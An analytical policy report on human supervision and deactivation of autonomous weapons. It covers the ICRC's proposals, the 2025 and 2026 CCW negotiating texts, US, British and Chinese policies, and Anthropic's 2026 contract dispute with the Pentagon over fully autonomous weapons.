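Others argue that a decision made at launch rests on assumptions that may soon be wrong. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human supervision seems necessary "in all but the most static and predictable targeting and conflict environments".

The ICRC points to the continuing duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. This duty would be pointless if instructions issued in advance were a sufficient precaution. But the ICRC also holds that each strike is an attack that begins at activation. When the weapon is activated, the commander must therefore judge every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time during the mission.

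The ICRC asks commanders to allow only for changes that are reasonably foreseeable. Even when a commander has done so, a supervisor is there to respond to changes that nobody expected, such as the arrival of a column of refugees.

Work's own principles also assume that somebody is watching, at least some of the time. The last one requires commanders to act if they obtain evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected or is operating unlawfully. If a munition has no data link and nobody is observing the area, they will get that evidence only after the strike.

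### Three kinds of control

The 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC combines the two views. Boulanin and colleagues say that users must be reasonably certain what effects the weapon will have, and that the use of force must reflect the users' judgment and intent. They sort the ways to achieve this into three kinds.

| Kind of control | What it includes | For the loitering munition |
| --- | --- | --- |
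| Limits on the weapon | Target type, area, duration, effects, fail-safe mechanisms | Armoured vehicles only, for ten minutes |
| Limits on the environment | Choosing places without civilians, or keeping civilians out | Closing the road before launch |
| Human-machine interaction | Supervision, vetoes, deactivation | An operator with live video and an abort command |

When one kind of control is weak, the others must be stronger. If the enemy will probably jam the link, the study recommends a fail-safe mechanism and tighter limits on targets. If an attack happens too fast for people to follow, as when a ship defends itself against a salvo of missiles, both the weapon and its surroundings need stricter limits. In a populated area, where an army can't keep civilians out, the weapon needs limits on where and how long it operates, as well as supervision throughout the mission.

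Boulanin and colleagues would allow unsupervised attacks only by weapons that attack objects, and only in narrow circumstances where the other two kinds of control make the user sufficiently certain that nobody and nothing protected is at risk. For weapons that attack people, they think supervision is likely to be necessary in all circumstances, and that human approval of each target may be too.

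Supervision takes many people, which partly explains why armies look for substitutes. The study cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Ten munitions with one payload each would need 21 people. An army that can spare only five would have to accept a smaller search area or a shorter mission.

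But the substitutes sometimes fail. Nobody can supervise a landmine, so armies relied on fences and warning signs to keep civilians away, but these did not protect civilians well enough. Exclusion zones are probably easier to enforce at sea and in the air, where military forces can see intruders on radar and warn them by radio. The study also does not quantify these trade-offs, so a commander cannot use it to work out how much smaller a search area must be to make up for a lost video link.

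### How much does a smaller box help?

A simple formula gives a rough answer:

expected wrongful engagements = density of civilian objects × area searched × chance of mistaking one for a target

Suppose there is one civilian truck for every two square kilometres, and the munition has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a truck for an armoured vehicle. In the 10-by-10-kilometre box, it would mistake one truck on average (0.5 × 100 × 0.02 = 1). Halving each side of the box reduces that average to 0.25.

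This treats the traffic as if it stood still. If the trucks drive straight across the box at 50 kilometres an hour, new ones keep arriving. Let D be the density, p the chance of a mistake, L the length of one side of the box, v the speed of the trucks and T the duration of the search. The expected number of mistakes is then

p × D × (L² + L × v × T)

The first term in the brackets accounts for the trucks present at the start, and the second for those that drive in later. The table assumes that the munition's sensors detect every truck.

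| Search box | At one moment | In ten minutes | In one hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 × 10 km | 1.00 | 1.83 | 6.00 |
| 5 × 5 km | 0.25 | 0.67 | 2.75 |
| 2 × 2 km | 0.04 | 0.21 | 1.04 |

A munition can strike only once, so a figure of 6 means it will almost certainly mistake a truck for a target unless it finds a real target first.

Over an hour, halving the sides of the box cuts the expected mistakes by only about half, because most of the trucks come from outside. Limits on area and time work much better together. Going from the largest box for an hour to the smallest for ten minutes cuts the expected mistakes by a factor of 29.

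Limits like these can prevent more mistakes than a weak supervisor. In a ten-minute search, going from the largest box to the middle one prevents 64 per cent of the mistakes, while the earlier example assumed that a hurried supervisor's glance catches 30 per cent.

But a smaller box also contains fewer tanks. If tanks and trucks are spread evenly and move alike, shrinking the box reduces the strikes on both by the same proportion, so the share of strikes that hit trucks stays the same. To reduce that share, the commander has to place the box where there are tanks and few trucks. Choosing the box's position may therefore require more judgment than choosing its size.

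The formula doesn't count harm to people such as the driver of a truck beside a correctly identified tank or a soldier who was trying to surrender. It counts a strike on a full school bus and a strike on a lone driver as one mistake each. It also needs a value for p, which nobody knows for conditions the makers have not tested.

The density can also change during the mission. If refugees fleeing the fighting put ten times as many vehicles on the road, every figure in the table is ten times too low. The limits set at launch stay the same, but a supervisor who sees the refugees can call the munition back.

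### Meaningful human control

The best-known phrase for what people should keep is "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, introduced it in 2013. The group had already called for a red line at fully autonomous targeting in *Ban autonomous armed robots*. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group, broke the phrase down into predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

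ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* describes a proposed "Principle of Human Control", which its author considered new because the threat it addressed was new. Heyns (2017) saw the question of whether there is meaningful human control as an emerging "helpful tool".

The phrase "meaningful human control" was popular partly because people could agree on it without agreeing on what it required. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, complains about this in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (*Technology and Society*, 2019). The phrase could mean that a person launches the weapon, possibly from 4,000 miles away, or that a person monitors it until impact.

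In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and is really their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this to people and machines working together, and arrived at two conditions:

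- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** what the system does leads back to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to watch the weapon, so a commander who is asleep during the attack might meet both. Giving an operator a veto does not guarantee that either condition is met.

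In the munition example, the officer wants to destroy enemy armour and spare civilians. The munition responds only to what its sensors detect, such as a vehicle's shape. On a stretch of front with no civilians, this is good enough for tracking, because any vehicle with the right shape is one the officer would want to hit. But if a bus stops beside a tank, the munition would attack even though the officer would hold fire.

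An army could restore tracking by programming the munition to break off when it detects a bus, by moving the box away from the road, or by giving an operator a veto. All three make the munition's behaviour respond to the same reason, which helps explain why one kind of control can sometimes replace another.

Tracing can fail even if everyone does their job. Suppose the munition tends to mistake armoured ambulances for troop carriers. The engineer who tested it knows this, but does not know that there is a field hospital inside the search box. The officer knows about the hospital but not about this flaw. If the munition hits an ambulance, nobody will have known enough to foresee it. Adding an operator who sees only the label "troop carrier" would not fix this, but warning the officer about the flaw during training would.

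The two conditions are more useful for finding faults than for setting a legal standard, because both are a matter of degree and neither specifies a minimum. Tracking also depends on which reasons are relevant, and a munition cannot track reasons that its users haven't settled. In the survey by Statman and colleagues, officers and academics disagreed about how many civilian deaths an attack on a headquarters would justify.

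### Certifying weapons by how uncertain the engagement is

Cummings would replace meaningful human control with what she calls meaningful human certification, which has two layers. First, senior people would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Second, the manufacturer and the armed forces would prove in rigorous tests that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people would in similar circumstances, with safeguards against hacking. How much a machine may do would depend on how uncertain the engagement is.

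Her example of low uncertainty is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. A satellite-guided American bomb killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error.

Planners usually have days or weeks to prepare a strike on a building. The pilot mostly has to bring the bomb to the right point in the sky, often under heavy stress. Cummings concludes that the most meaningful human control over such a strike is the final approval of the target, and that a missile can do the pilot's part.

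Her example of high uncertainty is the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, which killed 26 people. One controller on an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area. Another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighter pilots, did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors.

People did badly in that case, but Cummings thought in 2019 that a machine would do worse, because image recognition could fail to identify a school bus lying on its side. If a weapon proved better than people at identifying moving targets, she thinks armies would be obliged to use it.

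The embassy case shows a weakness in her scale. The planners had little reason to think the strike was uncertain, because they did not know that their information was wrong. The same may be true of the school in Minab, if outdated coordinates caused that strike. Certification by uncertainty therefore requires someone to check the planners' information independently.

Her low-uncertainty category also consists mostly of strikes on buildings that a person has chosen. A missile used this way is not an autonomous weapon under the 2026 characterization. Her test effectively bans munitions that search for moving vehicles until somebody produces the required proof.

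The proposal would still be better than relying on a commander's general confidence that a weapon's effects are foreseeable. A certificate could state the terrain, weather and traffic in which the weapon was tested, and a commander who launched it in other conditions would have to justify the decision. Technology and Society adds an incentive for honest testing, since Cummings would end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

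### Should autonomous weapons be allowed to target people?

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and within limits on area, duration and the number of strikes.

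The argument against targeting people follows from the commander's duty to judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful. A commander can do this only if the targets' legal status is likely to stay the same until the weapon strikes. An enemy submarine is likely to remain a lawful target for the next hour, but a soldier can become protected within seconds, for example by surrendering.

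The signs of such a change also vary too much for a general target profile, according to the ICRC. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. An army that used many weapons unable to recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers might leave nobody alive. This could violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

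Similar reasoning supports the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. A munition that targets the kind of utility truck enemy soldiers use may well hit civilians fleeing in the same kind of truck.

The ICRC also relies on precedent. Like the landmine treaty, a 1995 protocol on lasers bans only weapons meant for use against people. It forbids lasers designed to blind them but not lasers that damage equipment. Countries agreed to the laser ban before anyone used such weapons in battle, which the ICRC thinks made it easier to keep.

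The legal argument for the ICRC's ban is strongest for weapons that nobody supervises, since an operator could veto some mistakes. Better software may also recognise more signs of surrender. The ban would cover supervised weapons too, and including them is easier to defend when the operator has only a few seconds to interpret a gesture on a screen.

In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked the expert group to add both the ban and the restriction to its draft. It also warned in its working paper that police might adopt weapons developed to target people, although human rights law allows such force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric had jointly called for bans on both unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous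 weapons.

That month, a humanitarian worker argued in *The machines must not choose who dies* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) that automated force would do the most harm to those least able to build or resist it. On 20 November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's review conference had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty. Less than two weeks later, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) called on governments to urgently revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

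Campaigners support the ban on targeting people for moral as well as legal reasons. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites a global survey in which the most common reason for opposing autonomous weapons was that machines should not be allowed to kill. But a munition that targets a tank also kills its crew, and the ICRC's rules would permit that. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports the ban but stresses that it would not be enough on its own.

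The ban on unpredictable weapons needs a clearer boundary. The ICRC worries most about software that keeps learning after launch, but its position paper also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. Taken literally, that phrase could cover almost every drone with an image detector, including those whose software never changes during a mission.

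### Would a ban cover useful defences?

One objection to a ban is that some autonomous weapons save lives. Cummings notes that people need about half a second to react even when paying full attention, which is why armies let machines respond to incoming rockets. She warns that a ban would rule out technology already in use and future weapons that might make fewer mistakes than people. When Article 36 proposed its red line, it acknowledged that missile defence might need separate consideration.

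The ICRC's proposal largely avoids this problem because missiles and rockets are military by nature. A ship could keep its Phalanx gun. However, the rule that no civilians may be present, taken literally, would stop systems such as Israel's Iron Dome from automatically intercepting rockets aimed at towns, where civilians most need protection. A treaty could solve this with an exception for defence against uncrewed missiles, rockets and drones, provided the falling debris is likely to do less harm than the attack.

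Small drones are a harder case, since soldiers often attach grenades to models that anyone can buy. The ICRC counts enemy weapons as military by nature, and an armed drone presumably qualifies. But a defensive gun may not be able to distinguish an armed drone from a journalist's drone of the same model, so it would need either closed airspace or a person to check.

The ban on targeting people would affect guns that guard borders and bases. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that existing sentry guns detected people but left the decision to fire to a person. The ban would still allow this, but it would prevent armies from letting the guns fire by themselves, for instance when many attackers rush a base with few guards. Speed is a much weaker reason for automatic fire here than it is against missiles. Someone running at 5 metres a second takes a minute to cover 300 metres, while a fast missile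 takes about a second.

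## What supervision and deactivation powers do governments now require?

No international rule specifically obliges an army to supervise autonomous weapons, veto their targets or keep the ability to switch them off, because governments have not agreed on a treaty after twelve years of discussions under the CCW. The general law of war still applies, including the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Beyond that, armies follow national policies, which differ a good deal. In September 2026, the CCW's expert group also adopted a non-binding report by consensus.

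### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 was more demanding than the report that followed it. According to the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within international law. It listed five measures by which states should ensure this:

1. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.
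2. The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
3. The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
4. People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
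5. The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

None of these measures requires anyone to watch the attack. The officer in the earlier example could launch the loitering munition without a radio link and still comply with nearly all of them by assessing the attack's legality before launch, keeping the same limits on target type, area and time, and using software that does not learn in flight. A timer would satisfy the fourth measure, because its "and/or" wording allows an army to choose a built-in mechanism instead of a stop command.

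Read literally, the fifth measure would rule out attacks on people, much as the ICRC proposes, though nothing else in the draft suggests that the group had agreed to go that far. The draft introduces all five measures with "should", which in diplomatic texts signals a recommendation.

Elsewhere, the draft used firmer language, prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances". It also called on states to make interfaces understandable, train operators in the weapon's limitations, and reduce automation bias as much as possible. The consensus on all of this was provisional because the group had agreed that no provision was settled until all of them were.

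### What survived until September

The text changed several times over the next nine months. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new version dated 5 June 2026, a draft final report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September, one day before the adoption. The week after the adoption, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript.

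The journalist Oh Se-jin compared the June version with the adopted report in an article for the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). The table compares the December measures with the deletions the article lists.

| Measure in the December draft | Adopted report |
| --- | --- |
| Human judgement and control are needed | Kept, but reworded as "control and human judgment" |
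| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing legal obligations | Not among the listed deletions |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Not among the listed deletions |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Deleted |
| No significant change of mission parameters without human intervention | Deleted |
| Timely deactivation and/or a self-deactivation mechanism | Not among the listed deletions |
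| Legal review of later changes to targeting functions | Deleted |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Deleted |
| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Deleted |

The adopted report probably kept deactivation in some form, but the evidence is indirect. On 1 September, paragraph 36 of the draft still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to keep it. When the chair presented the adopted report a week later, he mentioned measures on how people exercise control and judgment but did not list them. A list of deletions may be incomplete, and the clause may have stayed with weaker wording. The outcome matters less than it might seem, because a timer would have satisfied even the December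 wording.

Losing the clause on mission parameters is more serious. Limits set before launch can replace supervision only if the weapon cannot change them. If a munition finds no tanks in its search area and its software enlarges that area, the officer's judgment about traffic in the original area no longer covers the attack.

Negotiators may have cut this clause only hours before the adoption. On 4 September, shortly before the group's last break, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that her government did not read "paragraph 36D" as ruling out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. The chair then suspended the meeting until 7.30 pm, according to the United Nations transcript. Either negotiators cut the clause that evening, or Türkiye had prepared its statement from an older version.

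The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" could weaken obligations that states already had. He left the matter to future negotiations. The same problem arises in any non-binding text about binding law.

### Arguments over the deleted clauses

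The dispute about effects that users cannot anticipate was partly about what the law already requires. Israel's delegation wanted to keep only the word "limited". It argued that the law of war requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm with the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects in order to use it. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objections and fully reflected existing law.

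Israel had a point about the wording, since Additional Protocol I forbids weapons whose effects an attacker cannot *limit* as the treaty requires and does not use the word "anticipate" there. But no commander can judge whether civilian harm will be excessive without some idea of what the weapon will do. The December draft also called only for as much foresight as the law requires in the circumstances, not for commanders to predict every surprise on a battlefield. The American argument that the clause added nothing is hard to reconcile with deleting it, because a redundant clause would have done no harm.

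The June version also called for states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what their weapons do. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative then offered definitions, describing traceability, for instance, as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them. Türkiye said absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

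According to Hankyoreh 21, none of the four terms appears in the adopted report. Traceability is probably the greatest loss, because it was the easiest to define and check. If a munition transmits or stores what its sensors registered before a strike, investigators may be able to find out whether the detector, the target profile or the operator was at fault. The chair says the adopted text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, but this is a weaker requirement.

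### Who has to exercise the control?

One of the sharpest disputes was over word order. The drafts referred to "human judgement and control", in which "human" seems to apply to both nouns, but the adopted report refers to "control and human judgment".

Pakistan had distinguished human judgment from human control in September 2025. In its account, human judgment answers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Human control is the ability to act on those answers, including by starting an attack, changing its target or stopping it once it is under way. Under this account, vetoes and stop commands are forms of control. Pakistan and Portugal objected that the new word order could let a machine exercise the control by itself.

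If they are right, software that breaks off an attack outside the search box might count as control even if nobody can reach the weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, another delegation argued that control should stay human because investigators need human control to determine who is responsible for a war crime. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to add "human" to both words. The chair would presumably defend the ambiguous phrase by saying that the parties would not all have accepted a text without it.

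### How governments read the report

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the report "a monumental result" and told delegates that their concessions were not a loss. Several governments had been less enthusiastic even before the final cuts. Switzerland described the 3 September draft as the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said further dilution would be untenable, but neither blocked the consensus the next day.

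In its statement before the adoption, which also addressed constant control, Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law. It reads every "must" in the report as a reminder of duties that a state already has. Because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, it does not accept that the report makes that treaty's rules binding on all states. It also said that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

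Russia agreed that people should control autonomous weapons but wants each state to choose how. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said the weapons could reduce harm in war. Under that approach, one army could require a live video link and another only a signature before launch, and both could call this human control. Austria warned that such a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

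Human Rights Watch regretted that the final text left out some of the progress of the previous three years, but in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) it judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

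### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate. The Irish-led group wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays an article in The Guardian. The United Kingdom did not join the group. The United States preferred to let individual states impose controls in line with the law of war.

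Support grew during the conference. Stop Killer Robots published a campaigners' count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Either way, they were a large majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, so one determined objector could block an agreement.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) of the advocacy group Lex International describes how the wording changed through the last night of talks. By his account, supporters of a treaty began with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, they gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a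 mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. It will then recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Every party can still veto the content or the legal form.

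Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant step forward. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate does go further than the previous one, because it asks the group to formulate the instrument itself rather than only "elements of an instrument". But a few governments had just struck passages they disliked from the September report on the last day, and they could do the same to the instrument.

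Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to look outside the CCW. Supporters of the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated among themselves outside it. Such a treaty could clearly require supervision and a stop command because no state could veto it. But it would bind only the states that joined, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined the mine or cluster munitions treaty.

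A binding duty of human control would also not settle what happens when an army ignores it. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, summarises this argument by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz in *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026). He says current proposals do not close the accountability gap when a weapon has no link to an operator. One of his cases is a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two fighters near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said AI had identified the targets and the users knew everything in the selected area would be dead. A rule requiring a stop command would not by itself establish who is responsible for such an attack.

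### The American directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the most detailed policy on autonomous weapons that a major military power has published. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The United States explained this phrase in a 2018 paper for the CCW. What is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation, and human judgment can consist of people's decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without manual control of it. The directive therefore does not require an operator to approve each target or forbid weapons that nobody can communicate with after launch.

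US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The interface must also give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions.

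This rule would require the loitering munition to abandon the attack or get human approval to continue if the hour ran out or if a tank it was following drove out of the box. The rule would not help if a school bus stopped beside a tank inside the box after twenty minutes, because the munition would still be within its limits. The weapon must be designed to stay within earlier human decisions, but the rule does not require that people be able to revise those decisions during the attack. The clause on mission parameters in the UN draft would have required nearly the same thing.

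Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, whether the design allows for appropriate human judgment and whether tests have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions.

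Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- weapons that only attack targets an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only materiel targets such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as jammers.

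The exemptions for defensive weapons give militaries a reason to include supervision. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A ship's gun that meets this definition is exempt from the senior review that an unsupervised gun must undergo. But the definition covers only the weapon's design, so a gun can meet it even if the crew has too little time to use the stop button well.

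The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive binds department personnel, but no foreign government or victim can enforce it. A secretary of defense can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### Changes in 2026 and the role of Congress

The Pentagon has been moving to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in the department's contracts for AI services. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, notes that the Pentagon also set up its own working group on autonomous weapons.

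Congress has so far mostly required the Defence Department to report to it. A law passed in December 2023 requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and a later law requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws make it harder to drop the directive quietly, but they do not prevent the department from dropping it.

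In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from letting AI launch nuclear weapons. A statute would be much firmer than a directive, because the defence secretary could not waive it unless Congress allowed waivers. The bill's effect would depend on what counts as authorisation. If an officer's decision to launch a munition is enough, the bill would change little, but if someone has to authorise the attack on each target, it would require a person in the loop.

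### British and Chinese positions

In its 2022 policy paper on AI in defence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British government opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Depending on the case, this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* argues that real-time supervision can be an unnecessary constraint, for example when a ship must defend itself against hypersonic missiles.

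That example supports the British view for missile defence, but not for a munition that searches a road for vehicles. The paper leaves commanders and engineers to tell the two cases apart and states no minimum for either.

China's position sounds stricter on deactivation. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and proposed prohibiting the unacceptable kind. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without any human intervention during its whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to go beyond what people expect of it. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

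Taken on its own, the paper's description of acceptable weapons would require a stop command that works throughout the mission, which neither American nor British policy requires. The paper's prohibition is much narrower. It seems to cover only weapons that have all five characteristics. On that reading, it would not ban an indiscriminate weapon with a stop button, or an unstoppable one that cannot learn. Many weapons fit neither description, and the paper leaves their status unresolved. China welcomed the September report and asked that the next mandate be acceptable to everyone.

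### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 a company, Anthropic, also tried to set a rule. It had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its model Claude was in use on classified networks. Anthropic's terms excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

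Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He wrote that the best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that such weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgment of trained soldiers. But he thought they might one day prove critical for national defence, and he supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research on reliability.

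This is an argument about evidence. Unlike the dignity argument, it would lapse if good enough tests existed.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having a veto. Officials argued that the law and the department's own policies already set the limits, and that no company should dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and an army has reason to worry about a supplier that could object in the middle of a war. But if the department did not want to use AI for such weapons, excluding that use would have restricted it little in the short term.

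On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them up to six months to switch. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label keeps a supplier out of military contracts, and the government had previously applied it to firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures and found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim, and neither decided who should set limits on autonomous weapons.

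### What a supplier's terms can secure

A supplier can refuse to sell, decline to adapt its model for a weapon, and end the contract if it learns of a breach, but these steps affect only its own product. Within hours of the breakdown, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI has published part of its contract with the Pentagon, which bars the department from using its system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which the American government has long maintained is not the same as control, so the clause may exclude very little. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies as they stood at signing, so a later, weaker directive would not loosen the restriction.

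The company also relied on a technical limit, supplying its models only through the cloud. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This safeguard is stronger than a promise because the buyer never receives a copy to install. It works less well if the weapon has a good data link, since a model on a distant computer could then direct the attack.

Terms of use are weakest where the supplier cannot see how its model is used. On a classified network, a company may have few ways to find out what officers do with it. A company has even less influence over a model whose weights anyone can download, and none over the small detectors on most attack drones, which armies can train themselves. Anthropic's two exclusions also did not cover decision-support systems, so a person who approved 80 targets an hour based on Claude's output would have been within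 the terms.

### Who requires what

The rules with the clearest requirements tend to have the least legal force, so the last column of the table matters as much as the others.

| Source of the rule | Supervision during the attack | Veto on each target | Deactivation | Judgment before launch | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law of war | Not specifically | Not specifically | People must cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Required | Binding |
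| Expert group's draft, December 2025 | No | No | Stop command and/or built-in mechanism | Yes | Provisional draft |
| Expert group's report, September 2026 | Not constant, in Türkiye's reading | No reported requirement | Probably kept from the draft | Yes | Not binding |
| Review Conference mandate, November 2026 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Instrument due by 2028, legal form undecided |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only as a condition for some exemptions from review | No | Procedures for operators; the weapon must stop or ask if it cannot stay within its limits | Yes | Binding inside the department, which can change it |
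| AI Guardrails Act | Depends on the meaning of "authorisation" | Depends on the same word | Not its main subject | Yes | Bill |
| British policy, 2022 | In some contexts | No | No general minimum | Yes | National policy |
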